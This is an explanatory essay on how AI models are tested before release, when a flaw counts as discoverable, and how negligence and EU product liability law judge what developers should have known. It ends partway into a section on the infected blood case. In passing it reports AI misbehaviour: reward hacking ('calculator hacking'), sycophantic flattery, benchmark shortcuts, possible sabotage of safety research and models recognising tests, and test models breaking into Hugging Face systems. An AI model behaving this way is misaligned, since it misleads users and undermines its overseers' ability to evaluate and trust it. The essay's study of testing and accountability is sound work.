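# What AI developers could reasonably have discovered before release

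## How AI models are tested before release

AI developers test their models before release, but some harmful behaviour still reaches users. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with a psychiatric illness that he is right to stop taking his medication. He stops and comes to harm. The developer replies that it tested the model for months and that no test showed it giving such advice. That may well be true, but whether the developer should have known depends on which tests it ran and whether another test it could reasonably have run would have exposed the flaw.

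Pre-deployment testing covers every check that a developer or an outside party runs on a model before users get it. Misbehaviour is conduct that the developer did not intend or has said the model should not show. Developers sometimes report that their testing missed misbehaviour. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes one such case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It began using a new model internally for long tasks, on a limited scale, and saw failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. It suspended access and built new evaluations based on those failures.

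### Why developers have to measure behaviour

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers build it in two stages. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the program on an enormous amount of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the text well. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then has the model answer prompts, rates the answers, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

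Developers have to run a model to learn how it behaves, because nobody writes its behaviour down as instructions. OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, on how its models should behave, but it is a target for training, not part of the program. The finished program contains the model's weights, and no one can yet work out from them how the model will answer a given question about medication. The model also picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

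### The kinds of check

The cheapest check is a fixed benchmark, a set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The developer's staff run it with a script and can compare the model's score with those of earlier models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists the usual causes of misleading scores. A score can be too high because the answers were in the training data or the model used a shortcut instead of doing the work, and too low because a missing file made a task impossible. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from shortcuts.

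Safety evaluations work in much the same way, but the questions are about harm. Staff give the model requests that a malicious user might make, or questions about suicide and health, and count the unacceptable answers. Bad results on some of these evaluations can block a launch. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used its measures of deception and hallucination (stating invented facts) more to track progress than to block a release. It said then that it would start treating such behaviour as a reason to hold a model back.

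Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt, by people or programs, to make a model misbehave. Developers use their own staff and hire outsiders, often specialists in a field such as biology or computer security. The result is a collection of failures, each with the input that produced it. Each failure proves that a flaw exists but doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter it. If a red team finds no failures, the model may still have flaws that the team missed in the time it had.

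Expert spot checks are less formal. Experienced model designers talk with a new model and judge whether it feels helpful and respectful. OpenAI's staff call these "vibe checks". They can catch problems that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. But they produce impressions, which are hard to act on when the quantitative results are good, as OpenAI found when it released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

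The next step is a trial on a small share of users, or A/B test. Some users get the new model and others keep the old one, and the developer compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. This is the only check on the list that uses the real population, but for the users who get the new model, it has already been released. The test also measures what users like, which might have been exactly the wrong thing to measure in the case of the man with the medication.

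In an automated audit, one AI model tests another, called the target. The developer's staff or an outside group gives the auditing model a task, such as finding out whether the target will agree with a user who is plainly mistaken. The auditor invents situations and plays the user over many turns, and a third model grades the transcripts. This produces far more test conversations than people could hold themselves, but it relies on one fallible model to find another's faults. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) raises the question of who audits the auditor.

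Interpretability methods study a model's internal workings instead of only its outputs. Researchers examine the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a prompt, hoping to find evidence about why the model answered as it did. The developer's own researchers do most of this work because few others have access to the activations.

Outside evaluators run many of the same checks from a different position. Some are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute; others are non-profits like METR, or companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessments that go over the developer's own tests, to see whether they support its conclusions, from assessments that apply independent methods to the model. Both depend on what the developer lets the evaluator touch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access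 to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort this access into levels:

- With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model prompts and read what comes back, sometimes including its written reasoning.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens everything, including the activations and the ability to train the model further.

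Outside testers often get only black-box access, meaning they can prompt a model and read its outputs but cannot inspect its internals. This access can still be very useful if the developer first removes the model's safeguards, because a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or is refusing to use it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that OpenAI had given outside evaluators a version with its safety filters off and a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

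### Capability and propensity

Tests of AI models can measure capability, which is what a model is able to do, or propensity, which is what it tends to do when it could act otherwise. The two kinds of test look similar when described, but a capability test that finds no problem suggests that the model can't do something harmful, while a propensity test that finds none suggests only that it tends not to.

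The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests models' hacking capability by measuring how far they get on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. According to OpenAI, performance improved by up to 59% when the institute raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and it was still improving at the largest budget. The score was therefore a lower bound on what the model could do. A capability test can show that a model has a skill, but a failure to show it may only mean that the tester stopped too early.

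In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested propensity by placing four models as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looking for sabotage of safety research. A model that can write research code can also write bad research code, so the question is whether it does so unprompted. A bigger budget does not answer this question the way it does for hacking, because the tester has to guess which situations would bring out the behaviour, and the model may recognise the situation as a test. OpenAI's playbook for evaluators sets propensity claims aside as needing more work.

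The model can clearly write the advice about medication. It is harder to determine whether the model will give that advice, and to whom, and the methods for testing such behavior are less settled than those for measuring skill.

### From test results to a release decision

For the most serious risks, the large developers have written safety frameworks that set out in advance how test results should affect release. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a company using such a framework names capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. It then tests whether a new model has reached one of these thresholds.

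Developers usually start with a quick comparison between the new model and an older one they have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, they can stop there. If it does not, testers check whether the model removes the bottlenecks that hold novices back. For example, experts may believe that novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, so testers check whether the model can provide it. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate the threat by having novices attempt a harmless substitute for the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Under some frameworks, crossing a threshold triggers a fixed set of safeguards, while under others the company reassesses the risk with safeguards in place and then decides how to proceed.

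The public learns about most of this testing from the system card, a document describing safety tests that a developer publishes with a major model. It is the natural first piece of evidence in a dispute over a missed flaw because it records what the developer looked for. OpenAI publishes system cards for major launches, but smaller updates may come with much less documentation. The GPT-4o update had only brief release notes.

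The frameworks focus on catastrophic risks. Their thresholds mostly do not cover flattery, invented facts or bad personal advice, and decisions about these problems have depended more on the judgement of the staff who approve a launch. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that its review of general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its review of the safety risks it formally tracked. A developer can therefore follow its framework fully and still have no test that would block the release of a model that behaves in these harmful ways.

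### Time, access and money in 2026

Outside evaluators work under tighter limits than the developer's own staff. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some unnamed testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, also shows short testing periods, but a less steady decline. Its dates were collected from public documents with the help of an AI model and some spot checks, so single entries should be treated with caution. METR had three weeks to evaluate GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had three working days, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would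 have taken too long to develop. But METR had only six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, so its three weeks with GPT-5 looks more like an exception than the old norm.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. The Code also calls for "appropriate" access to the model but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not define what that means in practice.

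Limited access further reduces the time evaluators have for testing. Axios found that evaluators often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that the developer caps their usage at a level they quickly reach. Since scores on hard tasks can keep rising with more use of the model, an evaluator who reaches the cap may well report a model as weaker than it is.

Bigger tests also cost more because they use more computing power, and good test material can itself be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with governments.

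Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thinks all these limits exist because companies grant access voluntarily and evaluators have to avoid antagonizing them. His view gained some support in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing.

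More time for testing just before release would not catch every problem. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no check on the finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had urged developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, though it still called pre-deployment testing likely necessary.

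In November, OpenAI let in four organisations as "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. This is a large change in how much time outside assessors get. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months looking at training, evaluations and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's own evaluations capture deception and manipulation.

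OpenAI's embedded assessors have less access than the word "embedded" suggests. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

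Talking to staff is an important part of an audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to ask gets nothing done. But Chiodo also thinks auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it harder to criticise them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its findings should be able to see what it was not allowed to examine.

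## What makes a flaw discoverable

A flaw is discoverable if a specified test, run with specified time, money and access to the model, would probably have revealed it before release. The same flaw in the same model can therefore be discoverable or not, depending on who looks for it, what question they are trying to answer, which method they use, how long they spend and how much of the model they can see.

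Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the harm rates developers publish depend on the model, but also on how the evaluator provokes it, what the scoring rule counts as harm, what threat the evaluator has in mind and how the evaluator samples the trials.

### One flaw, several answers

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 with a flaw that its researchers call "calculator hacking". It is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high marks in training but isn't what the developer wanted. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) concluded that an automated audit would have exposed the flaw before release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the newer model write the next reply. The audit then searched these replies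 for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet.

Whether developers can discover a flaw depends on the test they use. OpenAI also tests its models on "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The published results cover only forbidden content, such as sexual material, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model engages in calculator hacking.

Whether a flaw can be found also depends on budget and time. In GPT-5.4, a later model, calculator hacking appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, someone who could afford to replay only 1,000 conversations would probably have seen none. Time matters because someone has to decide which of the audit's findings are real, and the three working days that the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6 might not be enough.

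OpenAI could draw on its own users' conversations, but an outside group would have to start from a public collection such as WildChat. The forecasts Williams and colleagues made from WildChat were weaker but still informative.

The tester also has to check for the right kind of misbehaviour. To count known misbehaviours, the researchers used graders, AI models that each check replies for one kind of misbehaviour. A grader that checks for sexual content won't flag a calculator hack. OpenAI had a similar problem with its GPT-4o update. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, for some time, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for it and did not explicitly ask its hands-on testers to look for it.

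The definition also requires that the test would "probably" have revealed the flaw. A tester can estimate this probability by repeatedly running the test on a positive control, a model known to have the flaw, and counting how often the test catches it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the catch rate. In a dispute about a released model, an investigator can use that model as the control and rerun the developer's old test on it. The test must also be able to pass a sound model. If a red team gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, getting harmful output from a model doesn't help show whether it is unsafe.

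### Knowing the class, the rate or the input

A developer can know that a class of flaw exists without knowing how often it occurs in a particular model or which inputs trigger it. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI knew that its models could engage in calculator hacking and had a grader for it. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the environment, their largest error for any of the 20 misbehaviours they tracked would have been about 2.5-fold. So they could probably have discovered the rate with a better simulation, but not with the one they had.

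In a dispute over whether a flaw was discoverable, each side can choose the kind of knowledge that suits it. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to point to the particular chain of events. If knowing the general type of failure were enough for blame, every developer would be to blame for every flattering or invented answer, since everyone in the field knows that chatbots produce them. Requiring knowledge of the exact input would excuse almost every developer, because users can type anything. It is usually more useful to argue about how often the failure occurs. A developer that knows the type of failure can often estimate its rate, and needs that estimate to decide whether to release.

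Developers often learn about a new kind of flaw from an earlier release. OpenAI, for example, uses AI judges to search past conversations in which the user's mood worsened and assess whether ChatGPT did something that might have caused it. Their findings are then grouped into themes. A developer that releases a model with a new kind of flaw is therefore easier to excuse than one that releases a model with the same kind a year later.

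### How hard the developer should have looked

A test may be possible without being one that a developer should reasonably have run. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, cite a well-known formula for reasonable care from the American judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. A test prevents harm only if it finds the flaw and the developer acts on the result, so for testing the right-hand side needs another factor, the chance of that happening. Suppose a flaw has a 5% chance of causing $50 million of harm. A $200,000 test that would catch it half the time is worth $1.25 million and is clearly reasonable. If the test would catch it only 2% of the time, it is worth $50,000, and the developer should spend the money on something better.

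How much cost, severity and likelihood matter depends on the standard of knowledge a critic applies. The standards below are listed from least to most demanding.

1. *What the developer knew.* Its staff had already seen the flaw. Finding it costs nothing more, so the developer only has to weigh the cost of a fix or a delay against the likely harm.
2. *What its own tests would show if read properly.* The extra cost is some staff time, which even a moderate harm can justify. Before the GPT-4o update, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. That was too vague to establish sycophancy, but it was arguably a good enough reason to spend a few days checking what was wrong.
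3. *What tests common in the industry would show.* Competitors already pay for these tests, so a developer needs a good reason to skip them, such as a product that can't cause the harm in question. Common practice can still be too lax. If a harm is severe and likely and the test is cheap, it's no excuse that nobody else runs it either.
4. *What the best published method would show.* This can be expensive. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and a company without users has no such records. It may be reasonable to demand this much for a flaw that could kill someone, but not for one that produces clumsy jokes. The date matters as well: their paper appeared in July 2026, after GPT-5.1 was already in use.
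5. *What only release could show.* More testing would not help here, so the developer has to weigh the risks of the release itself. It can start with few users and watch them closely, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that releasing a model despite a substantial risk of unpredictable harm can itself be careless.

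Severity also affects how strong the evidence from a clean result must be. In Kaur's analysis, this depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse, and the model had an even chance of being safe before the test, a clean result has to shift the odds a hundredfold toward safety to justify release.

Developers often defend themselves by citing only their own tests. Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's reply to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, in which the company said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Even if that is true, other companies' tests, or the best published ones, might have found more.

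### Three developers with the same flaw

Suppose three companies, Ashdown, Birch and Calder, release assistants with the same flaw. When a user describes giving up psychiatric medication as a step in personal growth, the assistant sometimes congratulates them. Ashdown never tested its model's health advice. Birch asked its model fifty blunt questions, such as whether it is safe to stop taking lithium, and every answer was good. Calder applied the best published testing method to a large sample of real conversations, paid psychiatrists to spend a month trying to provoke bad advice, and found nothing.

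All three knew that assistants can be sycophantic, but not which words would trigger the flaw. If only actual knowledge counted, Ashdown would do as well as Calder, and might do better because it has no test records that could be used against it. Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits can discourage testing in this way, because a record of tests may help the injured person prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. A standard based on what a developer should have looked for removes some of Ashdown's advantage.

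Birch tested for the flaw, but its fifty questions were a poor match for the way people talk about their medication. A positive control would have exposed the problem. Birch could have trained a copy of its model to praise quitting medication as personal growth, then checked whether the questions detected this behavior. Without that check, the clean result gave false assurance that the flaw was absent, and it may have made Birch more confident than Ashdown had any reason to be.

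Calder has the best defence, and Ashdown may argue that its own failure to test made no difference, since the best method found nothing. But one clean run doesn't show what the method would probably have found. If the method catches the flaw in nine out of ten runs on a control model, Calder was unlucky, the flaw was discoverable, and Ashdown would probably have found it by looking. If it catches the flaw in only one run out of ten, Ashdown's neglect probably made no difference to the man who came to harm. It was still neglect, because Ashdown couldn't have known that a search would fail. These rates are reliable only if the control resembles the released model, and a flaw that researchers train into a model on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

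### Judging a developer after the harm

Anyone who judges these companies will probably do so after someone has been hurt. People who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how likely the outcome was and how well others could have foreseen it, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight bias on judgements of negligence. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. One group heard a planning hearing about whether the city should pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter, when ice or debris might get stuck under it and cause a flood costing about $1 million. A witness said that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but had never reached the height of the new bridge. The students were told to hire the operator if they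 put the yearly chance of a preventable flood above 10%.

The other students heard almost the same evidence, presented as a trial. The city had not hired an operator, a loose barge and ice had blocked the river, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing. The students had to find the city responsible if the chance of a flood, judged on what the city knew at the time, had been above 10%.

In the hearing, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. In the trial, 15 of 26 (57.7%) held the city liable for not hiring one. Another group heard the trial with a warning from the judge about hindsight and a request to imagine how events might have gone differently. Nearly the same share of that group, 14 of 25 (56%), held the city liable.

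The study was small, the students decided alone instead of as a jury, and nobody told them that the bakery had the burden of proof, which may have widened the gap. Kamin and Rachlinski also allow that the students at the hearing may have been the ones who erred, because people may underestimate dangers that have not yet led to harm. A developer with a launch date to meet could easily underestimate them too.

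Professional judges show hindsight bias too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan with 84 German judges. Those who knew the outcome found negligence more often and rated that particular harm, but not harm in general, as more foreseeable. The researchers caution that the question about general harm may have been too vague. If the pattern holds for AI, hindsight will mostly distort judgements about the specific input, and a judge who has read the harmful conversation will think it obvious that a tester should have tried those words.

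Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, looked for ways to reduce hindsight bias in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one scenario, a farmer spends her flood-protection money on better kitchens for her workers. Participants who read that a flood then killed people judged that the flood had been more likely and the farmer more negligent than did participants who read that the river stayed low. Yet when others compared the two endings side by side, about four in five gave nearly the same probability of a flood for both. Estimating the risk before learning the outcome reduced the bias somewhat, as did imagining other outcomes. Having an expert state what the probability had been beforehand helped most.

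AI developers can provide something similar by publishing dated forecasts before release. Williams and colleagues came close with GPT-5.4 by fixing their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had changed their method after the model came out. Even a badly wrong forecast helps a later judge see what the developer had reason to expect.

Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can be real evidence of a bad decision, so the outcome shouldn't be ignored altogether. The strength of that evidence depends on how common the harm is. A hundred similar harms in a model's first week suggest a flaw common enough for an ordinary test to catch, while one harm in ten million conversations is compatible with a flaw that no practical test would have found.

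Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had at the time. With AI, an investigator can also repeat the search. An outside tester would get the released model, a description of the class of flaw and the developer's original budget, but not the harmful conversation. If the tester finds the flaw, the developer probably could have found it too. The tester must not already know the details of the case, so a suitable person may be hard to find for the most widely reported failures.

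## What the law says a maker should have known

If the man who stopped taking his medication sued, the court would have to decide what the developer should have known when it released the model. The law treats a maker as knowing what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. Judges developed most of the rules in disputes over ordinary products, long before chatbots. The same facts can lead to opposite results under American negligence law, where the main question is how a careful company would have behaved, and European product law, where it is what anyone could have discovered, however careful the maker was.

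### Negligence step by step

Negligence rules vary between American states, but a person who sues generally has to prove duty, breach, causation and foreseeable harm, each on the balance of probabilities.

The developer must have owed the man a duty of reasonable care. Companies that sell products normally owe this duty to the people who use them, so it is rarely difficult to establish. It is harder to establish when a user hurts someone else.

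The developer must have breached that duty by doing less than a reasonable company would have done. A maker's knowledge matters most at this step. Learned Hand's formula uses the likely harm that a reasonable company would have estimated before release. A company with no reason to suspect a danger was not careless in failing to address it. But a company can't avoid liability by refusing to look, because the estimate must include what it should have found out.

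The breach must also have caused the harm. If the breach is a failure to test, the man has to show that the test would have revealed the flaw, that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back, and that he would therefore have stayed on his medication. Ashdown, the imaginary company that never tested its model's health advice, could be careless and still win on causation if even the best test would probably have missed the flaw.

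Finally, the harm must be of a foreseeable kind, though courts generally don't require the exact course of events to be foreseeable. A company that doesn't check its assistant's health advice can foresee that some user will follow bad advice and fall ill, even if nobody could have predicted the exact conversation. A deliberate act by the user or someone else can break the link between the company's carelessness and the harm, unless that act was itself foreseeable. This rule is very important in cases about suicide and violent crime.

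### Industry custom and the expert's standard

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale struck off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Neither had a working radio receiver. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that heard them took shelter. The owner argued that tugs did not usually carry receivers. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that this did not excuse the owner. What an industry usually does is evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a new device, so courts decide what care requires.

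So an AI developer could not defend a weak test just by showing that its competitors' tests were equally weak. But radio receivers were cheap and already on sale in 1928, and they plainly worked. Anyone using the case against a developer would have to show that the missing test was similarly cheap, available and effective.

*Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973) goes further by addressing what a maker must find out for itself. Clarence Borel installed insulation containing asbestos from 1936 to 1969. He developed asbestosis and mesothelioma, a cancer, and died before his case came to trial. None of the manufacturers had tested how their insulation affected the people who worked with it. They argued that they could not have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until research in the 1960s established it. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against them. It held a manufacturer to the knowledge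 and skill of an expert who keeps up with the science in its field. It also held that a manufacturer must test its product, and that the amount of testing required increases with the product's potential danger.

The verdict in *Borel* rested on strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. But the court limited the duty to warn to dangers a maker could reasonably foresee, so the test for what a maker should have known was almost the same as in negligence.

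For AI, an expert's knowledge would include the published research on testing. Once a paper shows that replaying old conversations reveals flaws that ordinary evaluations miss, a developer can hardly claim ignorance of the method. Whether it also had to use the method depends on the cost and the danger. Under *Borel*, Ashdown's failure to test is itself a fault. Birch would have to defend the quality of its fifty questions about medication.

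### Dangers that nobody could have known

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), another asbestos case, the Supreme Court of New Jersey decided that a maker could be liable for failing to warn of a danger even if the danger was unknowable when the product was sold. The manufacturers argued that nobody knew of the danger at the time, but the court rejected this defence.

The court reasoned that makers can spread the cost of injuries over all their customers by raising prices. It wanted to spare juries a long and confusing argument over what scientists could have known decades earlier. It also pointed out that the state of knowledge depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so an industry shouldn't benefit from having done little. This last argument applies well to AI because developers do much of the research on how to find flaws in their own models, and an excuse based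 on the state of knowledge protects them most when that research goes slowly.

A maker can't warn of a danger that nobody can know about. It also can't set a price for an unknown risk, so it may not be able to spread the cost in the way the court assumed in *Beshada*. Two years later, the same court confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. It judged the drug's maker by what it knew or should have known when it sold the drug, but required the maker to prove that the knowledge was unavailable, because the maker was in the better position to know. California's highest court also rejected liability for unknowable dangers in failure-to-warn cases, in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991). Makers there have to warn of dangers that they could have known of from the best scientific knowledge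 available at the time. Many of the suits against OpenAI are in California courts.

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law judges often follow, adopted a similar rule for design defects in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under the commentary, sellers are not liable for unforeseeable risks, but they are treated as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. This is close to the definition of a discoverable flaw, except that the testing must be "reasonable" instead of limited to a stated amount of time, money and access.

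The rule also requires that a safer alternative was available. One is easy to find for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, because the company went back to the previous version. There may be no alternative if every known training method produces the flaw. California is less demanding because its courts also allow claims that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which depend much less on what the maker could have known.

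### The European development risks defence

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new rules for defective products, including software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. The recitals, or explanatory notes, in the law's adopted text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), confirm that a company providing an AI system counts as a manufacturer even if customers only reach the system online. A substantially modified product counts as new from the day the maker modifies it, so a large update could bring an older model under the new rules.

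An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The maker can still escape liability under the development risks defence by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered".

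The European Court of Justice interpreted a similar defence, from the 1985 directive, in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British law excused a producer if a maker of similar products could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission argued that this turned strict liability back into negligence. It lost because it could not point to any British ruling that had read the law that way. But the court defined the defence narrowly. It held producers to the most advanced knowledge in any field that was accessible when the product went on sale, regardless of the industry's usual practice or what the particular maker knew.

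The European Court of Justice left national judges to work out what "accessible" means. Its adviser in the case, Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, gave the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal, whose work nobody could reasonably expect a European producer to find. A testing method that researchers post openly in English is a much easier case. It should count as accessible even if no developer uses it yet, though a method that a competitor keeps secret probably should not.

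This standard treats careful and careless makers alike. If accessible knowledge would have revealed the flaw in the three imaginary assistants, the defence fails for all three makers, including Calder, whose psychiatrists spent a month trying to provoke bad advice. Otherwise, the defence is open even to Ashdown, which never looked for the flaw. Ashdown would have more trouble using it, though, because the maker has to prove that the flaw was undiscoverable and Ashdown has no results of its own.

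#### Software that the maker still controls

Most chatbots run on the developer's servers, and the developer can change them at any time. Under the directive, a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates.

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after release. The directive removes this exemption if the defect comes from software within the maker's control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The development risks defence is a separate exemption and still applies to software.

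Control may still weaken the defence, because it affects the date on which a court measures knowledge. The article refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control, while the recital on the defence mentions only the period of control. If judges follow the recital, a developer can't rely on a flaw having been undiscoverable on launch day. Suppose it releases a model in January, and someone publishes a test in June that would expose a flaw in it. If the developer is still running the model in September, the defence would probably fail against a claim by someone the flaw harms that month.

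#### Help for claimants

An injured person rarely has the documents needed to prove a defect in an AI model. Once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. According to the European Union's recitals, this can include documents that the developer has to compile for the purpose. A court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions holds:

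- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect or its link to the harm, even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. One example in the recitals is having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

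It is less clear whether bad advice from a chatbot falls under the directive at all. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In a 2021 case against the Austrian publisher Krone, the same European court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that its model's advice about lithium is information too. The man's lawyers would reply that software produced the advice and that the recitals make software a product "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage". They could also cite the recital under which a manufacturer stays liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, although that recital is mainly about products that keep learning after release.

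#### Opt-outs and national law

Member states can decide that makers are liable even for undiscoverable defects. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg removed the defence for all products, and Spain removed it for food and medicines. A state that wants to keep such a rule has to notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state can also introduce a new rule, but only for specific categories of product, and the rule has to be proportionate and serve the public interest. The state then has to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. Nothing in the text would stop a state from choosing AI systems as a category.

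Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant there could not rely on the directive against a private company, because directives bind only states. National judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows.

### The infected blood case

The defence raises a harder problem when makers know that a danger exists but can't tell which of their products carry it. The English judge Michael Burton faced this problem in the Queen's Bench Division case *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001).

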